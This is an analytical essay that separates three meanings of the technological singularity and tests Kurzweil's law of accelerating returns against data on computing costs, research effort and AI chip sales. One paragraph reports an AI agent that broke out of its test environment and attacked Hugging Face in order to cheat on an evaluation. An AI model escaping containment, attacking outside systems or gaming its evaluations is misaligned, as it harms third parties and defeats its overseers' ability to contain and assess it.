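# Which forms of the Singularity are plausible: accelerating trends and the intelligence explosion compared

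## Three different claims called the Singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical stage of history in which technology, above all artificial intelligence, advances so fast or so far that life afterwards has little in common with life before. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) gives a typical broad definition of it as an event or phase that will radically change civilization, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the twenty-first century. The word comes from mathematics. As a number shrinks toward zero, 1 divided by that number grows without limit, and the point at zero, where the division has no answer, is a singularity. Physicists apply the word to the centre of a black hole. Writers on the technological singularity have also borrowed "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing.

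A definition that wide covers predictions that have little to do with one another. Someone who says that the Singularity is near may mean that computers will go on getting cheaper on schedule, that nobody can say anything useful about the world of 2060, or that AI will soon design better AI. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence, so one has to know which is meant before judging whether it is plausible. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings found in the literature and sorts the main ones into three groups.

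### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest of the three claims, the intelligence-explosion view, is about machines that improve machines. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records that the British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959. The version usually cited is Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine before the end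 of the century, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction novelist and mathematician at San Diego State University, named the Singularity in the 1980s and gave the best-known statement of the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues for the event-horizon view, that technology will create minds greater than human ones and that at this point "our models must be discarded". Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because they ran into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. He listed four ways such minds could arise (intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain), and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

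The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever-accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge read this as a remark about ordinary progress speeding up, without the superhuman mind that he considered the defining feature of the Singularity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil starts from the acceleration of ordinary progress. He set out this view in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), along with the law of accelerating returns, which he says produces the acceleration. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) restates and expands the law, which holds that each stage of technology supplies better methods and more resources for the next, so the rate of progress itself rises exponentially. His bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines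 the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that human life is irreversibly transformed, and places it in 2045.

### Core claims and strong claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were mashing these ideas together into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) split each view into a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

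The core claim of accelerating change is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, so one can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

According to the event-horizon view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and a future shaped by better brains will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong form of the view is that nobody can predict such a future at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level.

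The core claim of the intelligence explosion is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away because each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as neutrons do in a critical mass of uranium. If each improvement leads to 0.9 of another, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to only ten improvements. If each leads to 1.1, the total grows without limit. The core claim holds in both cases, but the strong claim holds only in the second. Good's passage does not specify how many further improvements each one sets off.

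Yudkowsky states that the core claims support one another but does not explain how. If change speeds up further change, smarter-than-human minds may come sooner than intuition suggests. If such minds come, they can work on their own successors, which is another way for change to accelerate. A world that smarter minds are rebuilding quickly is likely to be stranger than one that people rebuild at their own pace.

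The strong claims contradict one another. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of superhuman AI to forecast the computers of 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, no one can make that forecast, because it would require outguessing a superhuman mind. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is true, the forecast progress is far too slow, because the engineers would by then be thinking at the speed of transistors. Those two claims also contradict each other, because "superintelligence will follow quickly" is itself a prediction about what happens past the horizon.

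The three claims conflict only about what happens after superhuman minds arrive. A forecast of when they will arrive contradicts none of them, so Vinge could name a range of years and still believe that we can't predict what comes afterward. He also didn't hold the strictest version of that belief, since he offered some guesses about the world after their arrival, including that progress would be much faster.

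### The shapes of growth

Much of the confusion comes from people using "exponential" for anything that grows quickly. The three growth curves that matter here behave very differently. Each starts at 1 in the table.

| Year | Exponential: doubles every year | Double exponential: number of doublings per year itself doubles | Hyperbola: 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | 2 |
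| 9 | 512 | about 7 × 10¹⁵³ | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | no value |

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Here it is one year, and ten doublings give 1,024. Growth in both of the other columns is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually exceeds every exponential, however short its doubling time.

In the double exponential, the quantity doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. Its values soon become enormous, but they are finite on every date. The hyperbola starts much more slowly. It takes five years to reach 2, and it trails even plain yearly doubling until less than four days before the end of year 10. But it passes every finite level before that year ends, reaching 100 with about five weeks left and 1,000 with less than four days left. Mathematicians call the end of year 10 a finite-time singularity because the quantity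 in the model becomes infinite at that point.

The difference comes from the doubling times. The hyperbola's first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit within 10 years. In the double exponential, the doublings take 12 months, then about 7, then about 5. These times also shrink, but slowly enough that infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. In hyperbolic growth of this kind, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the quantity, rather than to the quantity itself as in exponential growth. Sandberg explains that any power above 1 produces an infinity on a definite date.

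None of the three views requires growth to become infinite. Kurzweil claims exponential and double-exponential growth but says the rates "remain finite". Good and Vinge don't commit to a particular growth curve. Sandberg lists infinite progress as one of nine meanings of the term and adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also regrets that the name has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

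The shape of a growth curve does not determine its speed. A double exponential whose growth rate doubles once a century would look modest for generations. A slow start also does not rule out an explosion. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, the researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff", meaning a gradual move to superintelligence, but still thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, with growth eventually becoming hyperbolic.

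### Four premises

The three views rely on different assumptions. The four most important are that there is a steady long-run trend, that the future is predictable (or stops being so), that AI will improve AI, and that the necessary hardware will be available.

| Premise | Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Event horizon (Vinge) | Intelligence explosion (Good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Essential. Smooth curves across technology carry the argument. | Helps to date the arrival. The horizon itself does not need it. | Not needed. A bumpy or flat history would do. |
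| Predictability | Overall progress is predictable, though single projects are not. | Ends when superhuman minds arrive. | Not needed either way. |
| Self-improvement | Expected, as what keeps the trend going once humans are too slow. | Expected, and makes the change abrupt. A single superhuman mind would already block the view. | Essential. Without the loop there is no explosion. |
| Hardware | Must keep getting cheaper and faster. | Three of the four routes depend largely on better computers. | Open. Better chips, better software or better brains could drive the loop. |

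Kurzweil's view is closest to Good's on self-improvement, because he also expects machines to redesign themselves in ever-faster cycles. But he treats this as a new way for the existing trend to continue, "exactly what is predicted by the formula", and so sees no reason to abandon the curve. Good's followers think the old curve stops being a guide once these cycles begin. The two sides therefore agree that AI will improve itself but disagree about whether that changes any predicted date.

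The last entry in Good's column covers more than people usually assume. LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, points out in its entry on the Singularity that people with computer-augmented or genetically altered brains could also start an intelligence explosion. Good's argument leaves open whether an AI-driven loop could run on existing chips or would have to wait for new factories, which would greatly affect its speed.

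### What grows, in what shape, driven by what, on what hardware

The table can be turned into four questions about any statement on the Singularity. To its credit, Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 covers all four. The thing that grows is machine intelligence. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The growth is at least exponential, since he says information technology doubles in power about every year, which multiplies it by a billion in thirty years. The driver is the law of accelerating returns, with machines later contributing by redesigning themselves. The hardware is ever-cheaper computing, and he expects 10 quadrillion calculations per second, his figure for a human brain, to cost about $1,000 by 2020. All four answers make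 this an accelerating-change claim.

The billionfold threshold is also arbitrary, because nothing special happens to a smooth curve at a billion. AI Impacts, in its page on *The Singularity Is Near*, asks why the events that Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would not already count as a profound disruption. If he had chosen a million as his threshold, yearly doubling would have put the Singularity about ten years earlier. The quantity he expects to grow a billionfold has changed over time, although the date is still 2045. By 2017, in an interview reported by Galeon and Reedy (2017) in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, it was humans' own "effective intelligence", which would grow through merging with AI.

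Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is harder to classify. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The event horizon is Vinge's image, but Altman doesn't adopt Vinge's claim that we can't predict what lies beyond it. He predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable". He also describes progress as "one smooth curve", which is Kurzweil's view, and calls researchers' current use of AI to do AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is an indirect form of Good's idea.

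Altman's essay describes exponential growth in the pace of research and the wealth that comes from it. This growth comes from researchers with better tools, investment that pays for more data centres, and eventually robots that build robots. The amount of hardware keeps growing too. On balance, this is an accelerating-change claim in which self-improvement is one cause among several. Altman says that researchers using AI is not the same as an AI rewriting its own code. He comes closest to describing an intelligence explosion when he says that if a decade of research takes a year, or a month, progress will be very different. Those would be speed-ups of 10 and 120 times, and he does not say that either has happened.

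Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a purer case of Good's idea in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). He wrote that it might soon be possible to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, which would start "a process of recursive self-improvement". He states the driver explicitly and doesn't rely on a historical trend. But he leaves open the shape of the process and the hardware, so the sentence shouldn't be read as predicting a runaway. The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" also varies. The programmer Simon Willison, who tags blog posts with the term, defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors (Willison, 2026), which requires much less than developing them.

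### Evidence for the wrong view

Because all three views share a name, it is easy to mistakenly cite evidence for one in support of another, and journalists writing about the Singularity often do. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon*, took Altman's opening line to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. An event horizon in Vinge's sense is a limit on prediction, and evidence that AI is improving itself inside a laboratory would not establish that limit.

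A year later, the different claims were even more mixed together. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said within days, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk agreed in a reply to a post that mentioned the break-out. The incident is serious evidence about how well a company can contain its models, but it is very little evidence about a century-long trend or about whether AI research has begun to accelerate itself. The article also credits Kurzweil with a Singularity past which progress becomes "impossible to predict". In his books, Kurzweil argues nearly the reverse. He grants that it is hard to see past the Singularity, but insists that people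 can still make meaningful statements about what comes after it.

In fairness to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Kurzweil has blurred the distinction himself. In a profile the NZ Herald ran after ChatGPT came out, he said of a machine thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain that "we can't anticipate what it is going to do".

A century of data on falling computing costs is good evidence of that trend, but Sandberg judges that historical data of this kind can probably neither support nor dispute the intelligence-explosion and event-horizon views, because both concern something that has not happened yet. Vinge used the hardware trend to estimate when superhuman intelligence might become possible, which is legitimate if one also defends the premise that enough hardware leads to such intelligence. The trend cannot show what the new minds would do next.

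Sceptics make the same error when they treat evidence against one claim as evidence against the others. A slowdown in chip progress would weaken Kurzweil's forecast but not rule out Good's loop, which might run on better software. A proof that nothing physical can become infinite would refute almost no one, because almost no one claims otherwise. If 2045 passes without a Singularity, Kurzweil's date will have been wrong, but whether machines can design better machines will still be an open question.

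## Testing the trend: does technology accelerate along a smooth curve?

Kurzweil's forecast rests on the historical claim that technology improves along a smooth curve, which keeps getting steeper because each improvement speeds up later ones. If progress came in irregular bursts, nobody could extend the curve to a date. If the doubling time stopped shrinking, growth would be ordinary exponential growth, which is too slow for his forecast. And if each doubling takes more work than the last, the trend will continue only while the number of workers keeps growing.

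Kurzweil applies the law of accelerating returns to both the amount of computing that a dollar buys, known as price-performance, and the overall rate of technical progress, which he thinks doubles about every ten years. He therefore expects the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic is about right, since a rate that doubles every decade adds up to nearly 15,000 such years in a century, and he thinks the doubling itself speeds up. But nobody has a unit for a year of progress. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) relies largely on a list of how long inventions took to spread, from about a century for the printing press to a few years for the mobile phone and the web. His claim about computing can be tested, because people have measured price-performance for decades.

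### The derivation

Kurzweil derives the law in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He writes V for the velocity of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and the speed at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power:

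V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, with the solution W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge grows in proportion to how much of it there already is, like money at compound interest, so it grows exponentially and computing power grows with it. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, both double about every two years, indefinitely.

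That is only a constant doubling time. To make it shrink, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that society devotes to computing, and assumes that N also grows exponentially. Knowledge now grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by resources:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The last line has one exponential inside another, so the growth is double-exponential. The growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂N, so it rises as fast as resources do. Suppose knowledge takes two years to double today and resources double every ten years. In ten years knowledge will take one year to double, and in twenty years it will take six months. The doubling time would stay constant if resources stopped growing.

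So the second exponential comes entirely from the assumption about N. Kurzweil justifies this assumption by saying that cheaper computing attracts more investment. But in his equations N grows at the fixed rate c₄ regardless of what happens to computing, so they don't include this feedback.

The first exponential depends just as heavily on strict proportionality. Suppose knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V raised to some power, and that in every case it starts out growing as fast as it would if it doubled yearly. With a power of exactly 1, knowledge multiplies about a millionfold in twenty years. With 0.9 it multiplies about 6,000-fold, and with 0.5 only 63-fold. With 1.1 it becomes infinite before the end of year 15, which Kurzweil rejects because matter and energy are finite. He calls proportionality a conservative assumption because innovations multiply one another's effects. A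 better circuit and a better algorithm, for example, each make the computer faster by some factor. That is a fair reason to think the power might be above 1. But the power could also be below 1 if each innovation is harder to find than the last, and this argument doesn't rule that out.

### The historical record

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Exponential growth would form a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale, but his points curve upward. By his account, price-performance doubled every three years early in the century, every two years around 1950 and every year by about 2000.

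The machines belong to five successive technologies: the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. This is the strongest feature of the chart. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, and the growth began long before there were any. The appendix fits the chart with a formula for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

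S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It implies doubling times of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, which are close to his round numbers.

Other researchers have found super-exponential growth. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tests six measures (storage, bandwidth, calculations per second, and the cost of each), in many cases with more than a century of data. It also questions whether such trends can last.

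The curve is much less smooth than it looks on the chart. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, the economist William Nordhaus found that performance had improved by 55 percent a year on average since 1940, but by less than 30 percent in the 1960s and 1970s and by about 80 percent after 1980. At those rates, performance took more than two and a half years to double in the slow decades and about 14 months afterwards. Extending the curve from the 1970s would have badly underestimated performance in the 1990s, and extending it from the 1990s would have overestimated later performance.

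### Have doubling times kept shrinking?

For 2025, Kurzweil's formula implies a doubling time of just under 11 months. Recent measurements of AI chips give a doubling time nearly twice as long. *Chip performance per dollar*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers 24 AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. After inflation, average performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which excludes even yearly doubling.

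The doubling time is also 1.7 years over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016. Yearly doubling would have produced a 512-fold gain, and Kurzweil's formula would have produced a gain of more than 700-fold.

Performance per dollar has fallen short of doubling yearly since 2016, even after allowing for two reasonable objections to how it is measured. First, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip gets no credit for doing more operations on shorter numbers, even if AI models run just as well on them. Second, Nvidia charges a high margin. Google's TPU v6e chip, priced at what it costs Google to procure, gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Adjusting for both in full, with a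 factor of four for going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, gives a gain of about 370-fold since 2016.

*Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post that updates Kurzweil's chart through 2016, presents the contrary view and puts the doubling time at one year for the past 30 years. Even if that is right, it counts against the law, because it means the doubling time has stopped shrinking and growth over that period is plain exponential.

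The best case for continued acceleration counts software as well as hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls five- to tenfold a year, or halves about every four or five months. This is far faster than anything on Kurzweil's chart, but it is a different quantity, with only a few years of history, and it can't be extended back to vacuum-tube computers. A few years of steep decline also don't show that the decline is accelerating.

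### Tuomi and the semiconductor record

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish technology researcher, re-examined the chip industry's own figures. His paper *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* shows that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, never predicted a doubling every 18 months, though popular accounts say he did. In 1965 Moore said that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years and, without saying so, switched to counting components on the most complex chips.

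Tuomi then plotted the transistor counts of Intel's processors. The counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, about every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the mid-1980s, and about every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. Growth slowed over these periods, but counts jumped again around 2000, when Intel moved memory onto the processor chip.

He also shows how easily the choice of dates can make a chart come out straight. A chart could place the 16-kilobit memory chip at 1976, when it became available, or at 1983, when it sold in volume. Most charts of Moore's law don't indicate which kind of date they use.

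The price data are no more consistent. Studies from before the 1990s found that computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, halving every two to three years. For the late 1990s, one method gives a fall of 41 percent a year for desktop computers, which supports Kurzweil. Another method gives a fall of 17 percent a year for personal computers over almost the same years, which doesn't support him.

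Kurzweil answers that transistor counts are the wrong measure because designers also gain speed from cleverer layouts, running operations in parallel and better use of memory, all of which price-performance captures. This addresses the transistor counts but not the disagreement about prices. Tuomi goes too far when he says that Moore's law "never was valid". Intel's processors went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, doubling on average almost exactly every two years. The growth was exponential overall, though its pace was very irregular.

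### S-curves and milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, argues that exponential growth in nature never lasts. Something that grows in a limited space follows an S-curve. It speeds up and then levels off, because its growth depends on both how much it has already grown and how much room remains. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) reports that the gap between the two reaches 15 percent only when growth has reached about 13 percent of its ceiling. Total US oil production fitted an exponential well for almost a century, from 1859 to 1951, before it diverged.

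Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve. When one matures, he says, investment moves to its successor. This happened when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and transistors had already found a market in portable radios. In his view, the overall exponential is made up of successive S-curves, and it too will level off, but only after the Singularity.

Modis replies in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that slow periods separate the successive curves, which would make the overall path bumpy. He also argues that a cascade has an S-shaped envelope of its own, so it saturates as well. The economist Arnold Kling objects that Kurzweil gives no reason why a successor technology should improve at the same rate as the one it replaces. Four handovers are some evidence that it tends to, but four is a small number, and the fifth has not happened. Kurzweil expected Moore's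 law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular computing to take over, but the AI chips of 2025 are still silicon integrated circuits.

Modis's own forecasts have done no better. In 2012 he predicted that transistor counts would rise at most eightfold before reaching a ceiling. His newest data point was an Intel processor with about 3 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, released in 2023, has 92 billion, about thirty times as many. S-curve forecasters face the same difficulty as Kurzweil, because S-curves with almost any ceiling can fit the early data.

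Kurzweil and Modis have also argued over milestones. Each used lists of major turning points, from the first cells to the computer, that come closer together toward the present. Modis argues in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. But someone else could nominate the smartphone, or the neural-network methods behind today's AI, and no rule determines whether these count. People also remember recent events in more detail, which makes entries cluster toward the end of any such list.

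Kurzweil's milestones also follow a different curve from the double exponential he fits to computers. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis of the series, points out that the milestones lie along a hyperbola. So even on his own evidence, "technology" does not follow one law.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in 2011. They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complicated theories, so each further step takes longer. They called this the complexity brake. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises the argument that the brake matters because human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Programmers could get that software by understanding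 the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought the first would need a massive acceleration of science.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book and had ignored its arguments. One argument is that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks, because the instructions for building it have to fit in the human genome, which is small compared with modern software. Critics replied that a genome produces a brain only with the help of a cell, a body and years of experience, so the genome's size doesn't account for most of the brain's complexity.

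Much of this dispute is now out of date. AI developers trained large networks on large amounts of data without waiting for neuroscience, an approach closest to building from scratch. Software has also kept up with hardware. If the price of a given AI result falls at least fivefold a year while chips improve by 50%, then better software, smaller models and price competition must account for a factor of three or more each year. The brake may well be real for brain science, but Allen was wrong to think that AI had to rely on that science.

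### Technologies that never followed the rule

Some technologies improved quickly for decades and then stopped. The speed record for a crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976. Airlines began flying passengers faster than sound that same year but stopped in 2003. Cars have become much safer and cleaner since 1960, but that change is small compared with the change from horses to cars.

Kurzweil replies that the law applies above all to information technology, where designers can keep making the parts smaller. This restriction is sensible, but it weakens his case considerably. A law about computing can't show that technology as a whole accelerates unless computing transforms everything else, and that needs a separate argument.

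In a 2011 interview, he also stretched the category of information technology to include solar power, pointing out that total solar output had doubled every two years for twenty years. But the amount of solar energy a dollar bought had been doubling only about once a decade, so most of the growth came from people buying more panels.

### What each doubling costs

In Kurzweil's equations, a given amount of computing and resources always yields the same amount of new knowledge. Moore noticed as early as 1979 that this was not happening in the chip industry. Tuomi reports that, by Moore's figures, the labour needed to design a chip was growing exponentially, and with inflation the cost doubled every two years.

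The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but after some four decades this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. On average, each doubling needed about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

If researchers count as part of N in Kurzweil's second model, 18 times the resources should have made the growth rate 18 times higher and cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. The doubling time stayed at two years, and the extra effort went into keeping the old pace.

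Chip density grew exponentially because the industry's research effort grew exponentially too. This is the most damaging evidence against the idea of a law that drives itself. If the number of researchers had stopped growing, each doubling would have taken about 14 percent longer than the last, and the doubling time would have nearly doubled after five of them. A defender can say that chip density is one measure within one ageing technology and that a new technology would start with easier problems. That is possible, but the record of integrated circuits shows no sign of it. Machines could also do the additional research, but then the argument would rely on Good's feedback loop rather than on a historical trend.

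### Working the test on AI chips

Figures for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, are the most likely to revive Kurzweil's claim. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. This appears at first to continue his series of doubling times, which fell from three years to two years to one year.

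It isn't, because his series tracks compute per dollar, while the nine-month doubling time is for all compute sold. A company that spends twice as much on the same chips gets twice the compute with no technical progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that compute sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that spending grows about 1.7-fold a year, so larger budgets account for more than half of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

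Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures allow the same division year by year. The table shows the factor by which each quantity grew over the period.

| Period | Compute sold per quarter | Spending | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.98 |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

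In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, compute sales grew at a rate of about sixfold a year, the fastest on record. All of that growth came from higher spending, since a dollar bought slightly less performance at the end of the year than at the beginning. Since then, spending has grown more slowly and performance per dollar has grown faster, mostly because buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The last column covers only that one change of generation, so it would be rash to read it as a new acceleration. Epoch AI sees signs that growth in total compute has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

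Two other comparisons give much the same split. The compute behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold, which leaves growth of about 1.4-fold a year for everything else. The performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months, according to an earlier Epoch AI newsletter, so performance per dollar doubled only about every 29 months.

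Kurzweil could fairly answer that his theory includes rising investment, as N, and that N has grown even faster than he assumed. But in his theory, growth in N should shorten the doubling time of price-performance, and that doubling time is longer now than the one he reported in 2001. Spending also can't keep growing at its current rate indefinitely. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. If that grew 1.7-fold a year for another ten years, annual spending would exceed $40 trillion, more than a third of the world's current annual output. Well before then, growth in compute would have to slow toward the rate at which chips improve. That rate is currently a doubling every 1.7 years, which is exponential growth without a shortening doubling time.

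## Testing the dates: can the arrival of machine intelligence be read off a curve?

A curve can supply a date for machine intelligence only if someone picks a level on it and argues that reaching that level will produce machine intelligence. Kurzweil used a curve of computing power per dollar and picked the computing power of the human brain as the level. His date could be wrong even if the curve were perfectly regular, because he may have misjudged the brain's computing power or because a machine can match that power without being intelligent.

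### From one brain to 2029 and 2045

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By his formula for the growth of computing, $1,000 would buy that capacity around 2023 and the capacity of 10 billion brains around 2049.

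In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimates that matching the human brain takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. The low end comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that a computer needs about a billion operations per second to do the work of the retina, and that the brain is roughly 100,000 times larger. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be conservative, and so predicted that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing by 2020.

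Kurzweil's essay calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for machine intelligence. He expected the software to come from copying the brain's design. Brain scanners were also improving exponentially, and he thought they would lead to working models of every brain region by the late 2020s. His date for human-level AI, 2029, is therefore the hardware date plus about a decade for the software. By human-level he means able to pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from people.

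Kurzweil also got the date of 2045 by multiplication. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then perform 10³⁵ calculations per second. Ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each perform 10²⁶, so the new machines would perform a billion times as many, which is the ratio he uses to mark the Singularity.

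Kurzweil argues that an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move his dates by only a few years. That is true on his curve, where each factor of ten takes about three years in the 2020s. At the measured doubling time of 1.7 years, a factor of ten takes 5.6 years. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in 2025 at $2,000, performs about 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ operations per second. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ around 2036 and 10²⁶ around 2093. Counting 4-bit operations instead makes both dates about five years earlier.

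### What happened once the hardware existed

Later estimates broadly support Kurzweil's brain figure. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Simulating a brain in detail would take far more. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for copying brains into software estimated about 10¹⁸ operations per second for a model of neurons firing and 10²² for a model of their electrical behaviour. Carlsmith's range alone spans a factor of 10,000, which is more than 22 years of chip improvement at the current pace.

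The largest machines passed these levels long before a $1,000 computer could. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011, and China's Tianhe-2 passed his higher figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2013. His date was about three years too early, which is good for such a forecast, but nothing resembling human-level AI followed. The field's most admired result in 2012 was a neural network, running on two gaming graphics cards, that sorted photographs into a thousand categories.

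Training GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. By a rough calculation, the K computer could have performed that many in about a year at full speed, so the hardware needed to train GPT-3 existed nine years earlier. In 2011, researchers still lacked the transformer (the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017), the practice of training on a large share of the text on the internet, and any reason to use so much computing on one program.

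The comparison with the brain also leaves out learning. A figure in operations per second describes the computing power needed to run a mind, but the mind must first be trained. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years. Training Google's language model PaLM in 2022 took about two and a half times as many, and PaLM plainly did not match the abilities of a thirty-year-old.

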